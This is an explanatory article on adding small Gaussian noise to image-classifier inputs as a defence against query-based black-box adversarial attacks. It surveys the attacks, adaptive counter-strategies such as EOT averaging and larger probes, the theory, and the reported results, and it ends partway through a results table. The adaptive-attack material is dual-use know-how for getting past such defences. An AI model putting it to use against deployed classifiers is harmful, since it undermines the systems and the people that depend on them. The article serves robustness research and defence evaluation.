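# Gaussian-noise defences against adversarial attacks: reported gains and adaptive evaluation

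## Background: black-box attacks, added noise and adaptive evaluation

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The usual setting is image classification, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier label a photograph of a cat as "dog". Researchers have proposed many defences, but most failed against serious attacks, and those that withstood them tend to reduce accuracy on ordinary images considerably.

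The small-noise defence adds fresh Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve centred on zero) to every input at prediction time, at a level low enough that ordinary accuracy barely drops. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, and Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, both reported that it sharply reduces the success of attackers who can only send images to a model and read its outputs. The defence's value depends largely on whether this protection lasts once attackers know about the noise and plan for it.

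### Limits and access

A classifier takes an image $x$, a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 (one for each pixel and colour channel), and returns a score for every class. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition of an adversarial example. An altered image $\hat{x}$ is an adversarial example for $x$, whose true class is $y$, if it is a valid image within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ and its top-scoring class is not $y$.

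Most papers measure that distance in one of two ways. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. Under an l-infinity limit of 0.05, the attacker may change every value in the image by up to 0.05, or just under 13 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or all of them slightly. Qin and colleagues set the l2 limit at 1 for CIFAR-10 (photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) and at 5 for ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). An l2 distance of 5 spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels changes each value by about 3 levels.

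Real attackers have no reason to respect such limits. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but defend the convention by arguing that a model which fails inside the limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

To search for an adversarial example, an attacker needs a number to push down. The common choice is the margin loss, the score of the true class minus the best score among the other classes:

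$$L(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x)$$

If a classifier gives an image of a cat 0.70 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog", the margin is 0.50. An untargeted attack succeeds once the margin falls below zero, because the classifier then misclassifies the image. A targeted attack is harder because it has to make one particular wrong class score highest.

How the attacker lowers the margin depends on what they can access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, so they can compute the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise it fastest, and step the opposite way. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, but can use a transfer attack or a query attack. In a transfer attack, they build the adversarial example using the gradients of a different model and hope that it also fools the target. In a query attack, they build the perturbation from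 the target's outputs on many inputs. Score-based query attacks use the class scores, from which the attacker can compute the margin, while decision-based ones use only the predicted label.

Attackers need more queries when they see less of a model's output. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) ran targeted attacks on one ImageNet classifier. The attacks needed a median of 11,550 queries per image with the classifier's full scores, and 2.7 million with labels alone. At the price one commercial image service charged at the time, a million queries cost about $2,400. Evaluations therefore limit the number of queries, often to about 10,000 per image.

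### Three query attacks

NES, short for natural evolution strategies, estimates the gradient it cannot compute. The attacker draws a random direction $u$, queries the model at $x + \mu u$ and at $x - \mu u$, and compares the two answers. Here μ is the probe size, the size of the trial change. If the loss is higher on the plus side, then $u$ points uphill, and the gap shows how steeply. The attacker repeats this for $n$ directions and adds them up, each weighted by its gap:

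$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\mu} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ L(x + \mu u_i) - L(x - \mu u_i) \right] u_i$$

When μ is small, each bracket is close to 2μ times the slope of the loss along $u_i$, so the sum approaches the true gradient as $n$ grows. The attacker then moves every pixel value one fixed step against the sign of $\hat{g}$, clips the result to stay within the limit and repeats the process. Ilyas and colleagues used this estimate to raise the probability of a chosen wrong class and succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet images at an l-infinity limit of 0.05.

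Square attack does not use gradients. Its l-infinity version begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which shifts the colours up or down by the full $\epsilon$. At every iteration it picks a square at a random position, resets the perturbation of each colour channel inside it to plus or minus $\epsilon$, and queries the model once. It keeps the change only if the margin is lower than the best so far. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule. In a run of 10,000 iterations, their area halves eight times, first at iteration 10 and last at iteration 8,000. The pixel changes are always as large as the limit allows, so "probe size" has to mean something else here, and Qin and colleagues use μ for the size of the square.

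*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes an attack that needs only the model's predicted labels. The attack starts from a misclassified image, made by blending the original with more and more random noise until the label changes. It then moves back towards the original in repeated rounds, following the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label flips.

1. A binary search between the current image and the original finds a point just on the wrong side of the boundary.
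2. The attacker sends out a batch of tiny random probes from that point and records +1 for each that gets a wrong label and −1 for each that gets the right one. The average of the probe directions, weighted by these signs, points away from the boundary into wrong-label territory.
3. The attacker takes a step in that direction, halving it until the new image still gets a wrong label, and returns to the binary search.

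HopSkipJump gradually shrinks the perturbation instead of keeping it within a limit from the start. The evaluator counts a success when the perturbation falls below the limit. On CIFAR-10, about 70% of its adversarial examples were within 8 intensity levels of the original at every pixel after 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack, an older decision-based method, took 20,000 queries to reach the same percentage.

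All three methods compare the model's outputs for very similar images and treat any difference as information, and defences that add noise exploit this.

### Success rate, failure rate and robust accuracy

Papers on noise defences report their results in three different units, and it is easy to misread one as another. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attacker finds an adversarial example within the perturbation limit and the query budget. The attack failure rate is the remainder. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, so it also counts the images the model got wrong before anyone attacked. Chen and colleagues give the conversion:

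robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

If a model correctly classifies 750 of 1,000 test images, its clean accuracy is 75%. If an attacker then targets those 750 images and succeeds on 150, the attack success rate is 20% and the failure rate is 80%. The robust accuracy is 60%, because the model still classifies 600 of the original 1,000 images correctly.

The conversion holds only if the attacker starts from images the model classifies correctly, which is how Byun and colleagues chose their test images. If an evaluator also includes images the model already misclassifies, each one counts as an instant success. Noise complicates choosing these images because a randomized model can classify the same image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next.

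An attack failure rate of 80% means that one attack, with one set of settings, failed on 80% of the images. A better attack could succeed on more of them, so the measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value.

### Small noise and randomized smoothing

In the PyTorch programming library the whole small-noise defence is one line, which Byun and colleagues print in their paper:

`x = x + sigma * torch.randn_like(x)`

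The function draws an independent standard Gaussian value for every number in the image, and `sigma` is the noise level σ, the standard deviation of the added noise. The defender doesn't need to retrain the classifier, which still runs once per input.

At σ = 0.01 the standard deviation is about 2.5 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, so roughly two thirds of the pixel values move by less than that and 95% by less than about 5 levels. At σ = 0.02 these distances double. Byun and colleagues found that the accuracy of a standard ImageNet classifier fell from 76.1% without noise to 75.5% at σ = 0.01 and 73.9% at σ = 0.02. Over all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, though, noise at σ = 0.01 has a typical l2 length of about 3.9, not far below the attacker's limit of 5. The noise does little damage because its direction is random, whereas the attacker chooses a direction carefully.

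People sometimes confuse this defence with randomized smoothing, which also adds Gaussian noise to the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier as the one that returns whichever class the underlying classifier is most likely to choose under noise. In practice that means running many noisy copies of the image and taking a majority vote. In return the defender gets a certificate, a proof that no perturbation below a certain l2 length can change the smoothed prediction. If the top class wins with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, that length is

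$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2} \left( \Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B) \right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.25, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.32.

The certified radius scales with σ, so smoothing needs heavy noise. Cohen and colleagues used σ from 0.25 to 1.0, where 0.25 is 64 levels out of 255, and trained their classifiers on noisy images to handle it. Standard accuracy on ImageNet was 67% at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.0. They used 100 noisy copies for a quick prediction and 100,000 for a certificate. At σ = 0.01, the same formula gives a radius of 0.013 for the example. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, the certified radius would be only about 4σ, or 0.04, which is too small to protect the small-noise defence against attackers allowed l2 perturbations of 1 or 5.

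The two methods also use randomness in opposite ways. Smoothing averages out the noise and relies on the averaged prediction being stable, while the small-noise defence relies on the attacker seeing single, unpredictable draws. Qin and colleagues point out that a majority vote would help a query attacker, because less noisy answers would give a better estimate of the gradient.

### EOT and BPDA

An attacker who faces noisy answers can do the averaging themselves. The technique is expectation over transformation, or EOT, and it comes from a different problem. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted adversarial objects that would fool a classifier from any camera angle. Earlier adversarial examples stopped working when the viewpoint shifted or the lighting changed. So they optimized the average result over a whole distribution $T$ of random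 transformations $t$, in place of the result for one fixed image:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T} \left[ \log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x')) \right]$$

At the same time, they limited the average visible change. Their best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle that the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. For flat images, the transformations already included additive Gaussian noise.

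With a randomized defence, the defender applies the transformation instead of the camera, and the same method carries over. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used it against several such defences. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so a white-box attacker runs the defence $M$ times, with noise $\eta_j$ on run $j$, and computes

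$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[ L(x + \eta) \right] \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \nabla_x L(x + \eta_j)$$

An attacker limited to queries cannot average gradients, but can send each input $M$ times and average the scores, or take the most common label if the model returns only labels. As $M$ grows, the average converges to the defended model's expected output. This differs slightly from the undefended classifier's output, but the attacker needs to fool the defended model.

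Averaging $M$ queries at every point takes $M$ times as many queries but reduces random error only by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$. An evaluator has to decide whether to increase the query budget by the same factor. Under a fixed budget of 10,000 queries, an attacker with $M = 10$ gets a tenth as many steps as one who doesn't average. Qin and colleagues tested both fixed and increased budgets.

Some defences contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values to a few levels. Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, deals with these. Suppose the defence runs the image through a preprocessor $g$ before the classifier $f$, and that $g$ changes the image only slightly, so that $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker runs $g$ as normal on the way forward, and on the way back pretends that it did nothing:

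$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \big|_{x = \hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x) \big|_{x = g(\hat{x})}$$

When $g$ isn't close to the identity, the attacker can compute gradients using any smooth function that resembles it. These gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more iterations, but they point in the right direction often enough for it to work.

BPDA-EOT combines the two by running the random defence $M$ times, taking a BPDA gradient from each run and averaging the gradients. An attack on Gaussian noise alone needs only EOT, because the derivative of $x + \eta$ with respect to $x$ is 1, so gradients pass straight through the added noise. BPDA becomes relevant when a defender combines the noise with a component that gradients don't pass through as easily, such as a denoiser.

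### Adaptive evaluation

An attack is adaptive if its designer knew the defence and built the attack to beat it. Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks the most important part of an evaluation. They argue that existing attacks have settings tuned against older defences, so their failure against a new defence is very limited evidence that the defence is robust. They adopt Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works.

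Under this rule, the defender may keep secret only the noise values the model will draw for the next input. The attacker may know that the model adds Gaussian noise, and at what σ. Athalye and colleagues gave their white-box attackers the same knowledge in *Obfuscated Gradients*.

For randomized defences, Carlini and colleagues also recommend averaging over the randomness and confirming that the attack works when the noise is held at one value. If the attack fails even then, randomness isn't what stopped it. They warn that, as of early 2019, randomized models were the most common kind to defeat attacks that work without gradients. They attribute this to the state of those attacks, which might improve. On that view, a query attack would be expected to stall on a noisy model.

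An adaptive evaluation by a defence's own designers can still miss attacks that work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried to run adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that each defence needs an attack tuned to it by hand. For small noise, the obvious adjustments are to average over repeated queries, use probes large enough to stand out from the noise, or take gradients from another model. An attacker who has the defended model's weights can skip the queries and use that model's gradients.

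## How a little noise misleads a query attack

Under the small-noise defence, the model never evaluates exactly the images a query attacker sends. Byun and colleagues illustrate this with a function of one variable. The attacker queries the points 1.000 and 1.001 to find the slope between them. The defender happens to add 0.08 to the first and subtract 0.03 from the second, so the model evaluates 1.080 and 0.971. The attacker divides the difference in outputs by 0.001, although the points the model evaluated were 0.109 apart and in the opposite order.

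### The error in an estimated slope

In its simplest form, an attacker's gradient estimate from one random direction $u$ is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{L(x + \mu u) - L(x)}{\mu} \, u$$

where $L$ is the margin loss and μ the probe size. When the defender adds noise, it becomes

$$\hat{g}_\sigma = \frac{L(x + \mu u + \sigma v_1) - L(x + \sigma v_2)}{\mu} \, u$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent standard Gaussian draws. A smaller μ shrinks the true difference between the two losses but leaves the noise as large as before. The attacker then divides both by μ, which magnifies the noise.

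Byun and colleagues measured how much the noise moves the loss. They ran 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images through a classifier 100 times each at σ = 0.01, and the margin varied with an average standard deviation of 0.04. That is small for a quantity that can range from −1 to 1. But the difference between two independent readings has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.04, or 0.057. At a probe size of 0.001, the error in the slope is therefore about 57. At a probe size of 0.05 it is about 1.1. (NES probes on both sides of the image and divides by 2μ, which halves both figures.)

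Whether an error of 57 matters depends on the true slope. If the loss is roughly linear over the range of the noise, noise at level σ changes the loss by about σ times the length of the gradient. A deviation of 0.04 at σ = 0.01 then implies a gradient of length 4, and the slope along a random Gaussian direction is typically about 4 too. An error of 57 is about 14 times that slope, too large for the slope to show, while an error of 1.1 is only about a quarter of it.

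This is a rough calculation from an average over clean images, and the linear approximation is doubtful for the larger probe, which has an l2 length of about 2.8 on a CIFAR-10 image. But it shows why the ratio σ/μ matters more than σ alone. The slope and the error are both proportional to the length of the gradient, so the error relative to the slope is √2 σ/μ for any image.

Attackers usually combine many directions, which averages out some of the error. Under the same approximation, they need about 1 + 2(σ/μ)² times as many directions to estimate the gradient as accurately as they would without noise. They need 8% more directions when the probe μ is five times the noise level σ, and 201 times as many when it is a tenth of the noise level.

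Small probes are a sensible choice against a model without noise. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization*, split the error of a one-sided slope estimate into two parts. Truncation error comes from the curvature of the function and grows with the step $h$. Measurement error comes from noise in the outputs and grows as $h$ shrinks. If the noise never exceeds $e$ and the second derivative is $\phi''$, the total is at most about

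$$\frac{|\phi''| \, h}{2} + \frac{2e}{h}$$

which is smallest at $h = 2\sqrt{e/|\phi''|}$. Without noise, the best step is as small as the computer's rounding error allows. With noise, the best step grows with the square root of the noise, and even at that step some error from both sources remains. So an attacker can't remove the problem for free by enlarging the probe, although a probe chosen for a noiseless model may be far too small for a noisy one.

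The defender also has to draw new noise for every query. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) analyses the case where both evaluations in a pair share the same random draw. The draw then largely cancels in the subtraction, and the estimate keeps improving as the probe shrinks towards zero. A defender who added one fixed noise pattern to every image would only move the point at which the attacker measures the gradient.

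### Theorem 1 and the speed of gradient attacks

Qin and colleagues used the σ/μ ratio in a theorem about a whole attack. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the loss is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that moving the image by a distance $r$ changes the loss by at most $Kr$ for some constant $K$. It doesn't assume that the loss is convex, which would be unrealistic for a neural network. At each iteration, the attacker estimates the gradient from one noisy pair of queries and takes a step of fixed size, staying within an l2 distance ε of the original image.

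The noise also changes what the attacker is minimising. A single noisy output has no useful gradient, but the average output over all noise draws is a smooth function of the image. Let $L_{\mu,\sigma}$ be the loss averaged over both the defender's noise and the attacker's probes. After $N$ steps, the theorem gives

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \mathbb{E} \, \| \nabla L_{\mu,\sigma}(x_t) \|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2 K^{5/2} \epsilon^{1/2} d^{3/2}}{N^{1/2} \, \tau^{1/2}} \left( \frac{\sigma}{\mu} + \frac{\sqrt{2}}{2} \right)$$

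where $d$ is the number of values in the image and τ is the largest gap the attacker will accept between $L_{\mu,\sigma}$ and the loss averaged over the defender's noise alone. The left side is the average squared length of the gradient along the attacker's path. When it approaches zero, the attack is settling at a point where the loss has stopped falling.

The number of steps that guarantees a given value of the left side grows with the square of the bracketed term. It is 1.6 times as large as without noise at σ/μ = 0.2, 5.8 times at σ/μ = 1 and 229 times at σ/μ = 10. When σ/μ is large, these factors are close to those from the linear approximation. Qin and colleagues conclude that defenders should add more noise than attackers use in their probes. Their Theorem 2 extends the analysis to attackers who average repeated queries.

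However, Theorem 1 is an upper bound. It guarantees that the attack will have made a certain amount of progress after $N$ steps, and noise weakens that guarantee. This doesn't show that noise reduces the attack's actual progress, because an attack can progress much faster than guaranteed, as these attacks do. Even when σ is zero, the guaranteed number of steps contains a factor of $d^3$, which is about 29 billion for a CIFAR-10 image. Yet Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Supplementary Materials of Random Noise Defense against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, report that l2 attacks with NES on one undefended CIFAR-10 model needed about 380 queries on average.

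The main paper calls the resulting query count an upper bound, while the supplement calls it a "lower bound". The count is the smallest number of queries for which the guarantee holds, so an attacker may succeed with far fewer. The guarantee also concerns the gradient, not the label. A point where the loss has stopped falling may still be correctly classified, and an attacker can succeed without reaching such a point.

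Proving that noise must slow an attack would take a lower bound that holds for every possible method. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, proved one for a simpler problem. They considered strongly convex functions, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum, and gave the optimiser only function values with independent noise of standard deviation $s$. For any method, there is some function in this class on which the expected error after $T$ evaluations is at least

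$$c \sqrt{\frac{d s^2}{T}}$$

for a constant $c$. Doubling the noise therefore quadruples the number of evaluations needed for the same worst-case error. Methods that receive noisy gradients do better, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/T$.

This is good evidence that noisy comparisons unavoidably make optimisation harder, but it doesn't apply directly to image classifiers. Their losses aren't convex, and the worst function in a class may be much harder to minimise than the loss on a typical image. The attacker also doesn't need to find the minimum, since any point with a negative margin is enough.

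### Wrong decisions in random search

Attacks such as Square attack only need to know whether a change lowers the loss, which is the sign of the difference

$$h(x) = L(x + \mu u) - L(x)$$

Noise can reverse that sign, in which case the attacker keeps a harmful change or discards a useful one. Qin and colleagues' Theorem 3 bounds how often this happens. Writing $h_\sigma$ for the difference the attacker observes, and again assuming a Lipschitz loss,

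$$P\left( \text{sign} \, h_\sigma(x) \neq \text{sign} \, h(x) \right) \;\le\; \frac{2 K \sigma \sqrt{d}}{|h(x)|}$$

The sign can change only if the noise shifts the difference by at least $|h(x)|$. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a shift that large is at most the average shift divided by $|h(x)|$. The Lipschitz condition limits the average shift to $2K\sigma\sqrt{d}$, because a standard Gaussian draw in $d$ dimensions has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$. Qin and colleagues add that $|h(x)|$ is roughly proportional to μ for small probes, so the bound again depends on the ratio σ/μ.

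This is also an upper bound, and it is uninformative in the cases that matter most to a defender. The Lipschitz condition also limits $|h(x)|$ to at most $K\mu$ times the length of $u$, so for a Gaussian probe the right side is at least about 2σ/μ. Once σ exceeds half of μ, the bound is above 1 and no longer constrains the probability. The theorem can therefore show that wrong decisions are rare when the noise is much smaller than the probe, but not that they are common when the noise is larger.

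Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, get closer to the actual probability by treating the loss as linear around the image. For Gaussian probes and Gaussian noise on the input, their approach gives a chance of a wrong decision of

$$\frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\left( \frac{\sqrt{2} \, \sigma}{\mu} \right)$$

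The probability that the noise misleads the attacker is 9% at σ/μ = 0.2, 30% at σ/μ = 1 and 48% at σ/μ = 10. In the last case, the probe is a tenth of the noise level and the attacker does only slightly better than tossing a coin. The probability can't exceed 50%, so beyond a certain point extra noise barely increases it.

Some random-search attacks, including Square Attack, have an additional weakness because each new trial has to beat the best result so far. On a noisy model, that result may come from a lucky noise draw, and later changes that really help can then fail to beat it.

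This may explain why the defence kept SimBA's perturbations small in tests by Byun and colleagues. SimBA is a score-based attack that adds or subtracts a small pattern and keeps the change if the true class becomes less probable. After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, its average perturbation had an l2 length of 4.0 without the defence and 0.57 with noise at σ = 0.01. The perturbation should have kept growing if the attack were accepting changes at random, so its small size suggests that the attack was rejecting nearly all of them.

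### Labels near the decision boundary

Small noise can mislead even an attacker who sees only labels. It rarely changes the label of an ordinary image, but decision-based attacks work close to the decision boundary, where noise often changes the label.

Gaussian noise at σ = 0.01 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an l2 distance of about 0.55. If the boundary is flat near the image, nearly all of that movement is parallel to it, and the perpendicular component has a standard deviation of only 0.01. An image at distance $r$ from the boundary therefore changes label with probability $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$, where Φ is the Gaussian cumulative distribution function. This probability is 50% on the boundary and about 0.1% at a distance of 0.03.

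Byun and colleagues counted how often noise changed the label during four decision-based attacks on CIFAR-10, and compared this with clean images.

| Noise level (σ) | Clean images | Queries during attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 22% |
| 0.01 | 2.1% | 25% |

Ten times as much noise produced ten times as many label changes on clean images, but only slightly more during the attacks. A plausible explanation is that with less noise, the attacks get closer to the boundary before the noise interferes.

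HopSkipJump needs correct labels for both its binary search and its random probes. A binary search never revisits the half it has discarded. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, point out that one wrong answer can leave the attacker far from the boundary or on the wrong side of it. If each answer had a 5% chance of being wrong, a 15-step search would finish without a mistake less than half the time.

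The probes are vulnerable because they are small. Their l2 length is the current distance from the original image divided by $d$. On CIFAR-10, at a distance of 1, each probe is about 0.0003 long, and the defender's noise at σ = 0.01 is about 1,700 times longer. The label of each probe therefore depends almost entirely on the random noise the defender adds.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested how fragile HopSkipJump is by replacing a random share of the labels returned by a classifier of handwritten digits. Replacing 5% of the labels nearly quadrupled the attack's median perturbation, and replacing 10% made it six times its original size. They replaced labels everywhere, not just near the boundary, so this wasn't a direct test of the small-noise defence. They also built a version of the attack that copes with such errors.

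Byun and colleagues observed an even larger effect with Sign-OPT, a decision-based attack that looks for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. On undefended ImageNet images, the average distance between the original and the image being queried fell from 9.7 after 5,000 queries to 2.4 after 20,000. With noise at σ = 0.01, the distance rose from 41 to 88 over the same range of queries.

The theory is less developed for decision-based attacks than for attacks that use scores. Qin and colleagues argue that their analysis still applies because decision-based attacks also rely on gradient estimates or random search, but they don't prove a separate theorem. Nguyen and colleagues note that the result of a binary search with noisy answers has no simple formula, so they analyse a single step, in which the attacker tests a new direction at the best distance found so far. If the new direction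 is only slightly better or worse, the noise can outweigh the difference and reverse the answer.

### Why accuracy limits the noise

All of this favours a larger σ, but the defender can't distinguish an attacker's query from an ordinary one, so it adds the same level of noise to every user's image. Nguyen and colleagues show that noise is likely to change a correctly classified image's label only if σ is comparable to the image's distance from the decision boundary. In the linear approximation, this distance is about the image's margin divided by the length of its gradient. Accuracy therefore falls little while σ is small compared with most of these distances, then falls faster as σ becomes comparable to more of them.

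Byun and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 follow this pattern. Their classifier's accuracy was 91.3% both without noise and at σ = 0.001, then fell to 90.6% at σ = 0.01 and 87.6% at σ = 0.02. The second increase of 0.01 therefore reduced accuracy about four times as much as the first. The attacker has no matching constraint on μ, apart from the limits of the attack itself.

Qin and colleagues relax the limit by fine-tuning the classifier on images with added Gaussian noise. The fine-tuned model responds less to noise, which gives the attacker steadier outputs, but it should also respond less to the attacker's probes. As long as the loss is roughly linear, these effects cancel, and the σ/μ ratio still determines how much the noise obscures the slope. The defender gains because the fine-tuned model tolerates a larger σ.

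Without fine-tuning, Qin and colleagues used σ = 0.02, which reduced accuracy from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet. With fine-tuning, they raised σ to 0.05, and accuracy was 92.4% on CIFAR-10 and 71.2% on ImageNet. The noise was two and a half times as large, but accuracy fell by only a further one to two percentage points. Still, the total loss on CIFAR-10 was more than four points, and the defender has to train the model again, which the one-line version of the defence avoided.

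Nguyen and colleagues propose adding the noise to the classifier's hidden layers instead. How much the noise disturbs an attacker then depends on σ/μ multiplied by the length of the loss gradient at the hidden layer divided by its length at the input. They calculated that, for the same loss of accuracy, noise in the deeper layers of one CIFAR-10 network should disturb an attacker more than noise on the image.

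## What the original studies reported, including their own adaptive tests

In 2021, both groups that proposed the small-noise defence reported large gains against query attacks, with accuracy falling by no more than a few points. Both also tested an attacker who averages over the noise, and concluded that averaging takes too many queries to help much. Their results support that conclusion for some attacks and query budgets, but in other cases averaging worked well.

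### Attacks at their default settings

In *Small Input Noise Is Enough to Defend Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, an early version of their study, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) ran six attacks on ImageNet, mostly at default settings. They chose 250 images that a standard ResNet-50 network classified correctly and allowed 20,000 queries per image. An attack succeeded if it found an adversarial example within an l2 distance of 5.

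HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT and GeoDA used only labels. GeoDA treats the decision boundary as almost flat near the image, which saves queries. The other three attacks, SimBA, SimBA-DCT and Bandit-TD, used scores. SimBA-DCT is a variant of SimBA that works with low-frequency patterns. Bandit-TD estimates gradients and reuses information from earlier steps and neighbouring pixels.

Noise at σ = 0.01 reduced the mean attack success rate from 87.9% to 10.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.47%. The table gives success rates after 20,000 queries. Its last column is for adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples.

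| Attack | No defence | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.01 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 99.6% | 32.4% | 8.4% | 36.0% |
| Sign-OPT | 88.0% | 8.0% | 7.2% | 32.4% |
| GeoDA | 72.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% | 35.6% |
| SimBA | 74.4% | 50.4% | 10.0% | 27.6% |
| SimBA-DCT | 95.2% | 68.4% | 10.4% | 36.0% |
| Bandit-TD | 98.4% | 8.4% | 16.4% | 52.8% |
| Mean | 87.9% | 29.5% | 10.0% | 36.7% |
| Clean accuracy | 76.1% | 76.1% | 75.5% | 57.9% |

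With only 250 images, a measured rate of 10% has a margin of error of about four points either way, so the differences between most of the attacks at σ = 0.01 could be chance. The drop from 87.9% is far too large to be chance. Extra queries barely helped at this noise level, with HopSkipJump's success rate rising from 6.4% after 5,000 queries to 8.4% after 20,000. At σ = 0.001, SimBA-DCT's success rate rose from 46.4% to 68.4% over the same range.

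Most of small noise's apparent advantage over adversarial training in this table comes from how Byun and colleagues counted successes. They selected images that the standard model classified correctly, so any that a defended model already misclassified counted as successful attacks. In a supplementary test, such images made up 26% of the sample for adversarial training and 1.6% for noise at σ = 0.01. If the same shares apply to the main test, the attacks themselves added about 11 percentage points to the success rate against adversarial training and about 8 against noise. On that assumption, the two defences stopped these attacks about equally well, and the main advantage of noise was its much higher clean accuracy.

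On CIFAR-10, Byun and colleagues attacked 1,000 images using four decision-based attacks limited to an l2 distance of 1 and 10,000 queries. Noise at σ = 0.01 reduced the success rate of the Boundary Attack from 84.6% to 20.0%, Sign-OPT from 91.2% to 22.8%, HopSkipJump from 89.2% to 22.7% and GeoDA from 76.5% to 12.4%. The mean success rate fell from 85.4% to 19.5%. Random Self-Ensemble and Parametric Noise Injection, two older defences that add noise inside the network, had similar means of 20.6% and 18.7% but lower clean accuracy, at 83.4% and 85.2% compared with 90.6% for small noise.

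Doubling the noise from σ = 0.01 to σ = 0.02 raised the success rates of both attacks on the CIFAR-10 images, to 30.1% for HopSkipJump and 26.6% for Sign-OPT, plausibly because stronger noise causes more misclassifications by itself and some of these count as successful attacks. Byun and colleagues also tried multiplying each noise draw by a random factor between 0 and 1. Starting from σ = 0.01, this recovered about half a point of clean accuracy but raised HopSkipJump's success rate to between 28.5% and 32.6%, depending on how they drew the factor. They concluded that a fixed σ of 0.01 was better.

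The 10.0% mean attack success rate on ImageNet excludes the Subspace attack, which the same study also tested. This attack uses gradients from other models and succeeded on 61.2% of images despite the noise.

### Attacks tuned to the noise

Qin and colleagues (NeurIPS 2021) gave the attacker more help. In their main comparison, they tuned each attack's probe size and used whichever of 1, 5 or 10 repeats worked best. They tested on the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 1,000 ImageNet images, with 10,000 queries per image, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

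All seven of their attacks use the model's output scores. NES, Bandit and ZO-signSGD, which is closely related to NES, estimate gradients. Square attack, SignHunter, SimBA and ECO search for changes that lower the loss. SignHunter flips the signs of the perturbation, and ECO works on blocks of pixels. The l-infinity limit was 0.05, except for SimBA, which works only with l2 limits.

The next table gives attack failure rates, so higher figures are better for the defender. Where "Noise" is listed alone, σ = 0.02. The combined defences use σ = 0.05 because adversarial training, like fine-tuning on noisy images, lets a model tolerate more noise.

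| Defence | Clean accuracy | NES | ZO-signSGD | Bandit | SignHunter | Square | SimBA | ECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | | | |
| None | 96.6% | 1.0% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise | 93.6% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 47.8% | 22.6% | 11.6% | 54.9% | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 91.7% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 11.6% | 2.7% | 6.1% | 39.5% | 6.7% |
| Fine-tuning and noise | 92.4% | 51.6% | 73.0% | 84.1% | 40.7% | 37.8% | 86.3% | 87.2% |
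| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 80.7% | 86.2% | 62.3% | 47.6% | 49.9% | 63.5% | 48.4% |
| Adversarial training and noise | 87.4% | 84.2% | 92.3% | 89.1% | 73.7% | 73.0% | 91.2% | 91.1% |
| **ImageNet** | | | | | | | | |
| None | 74.9% | 0.0% | 23.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
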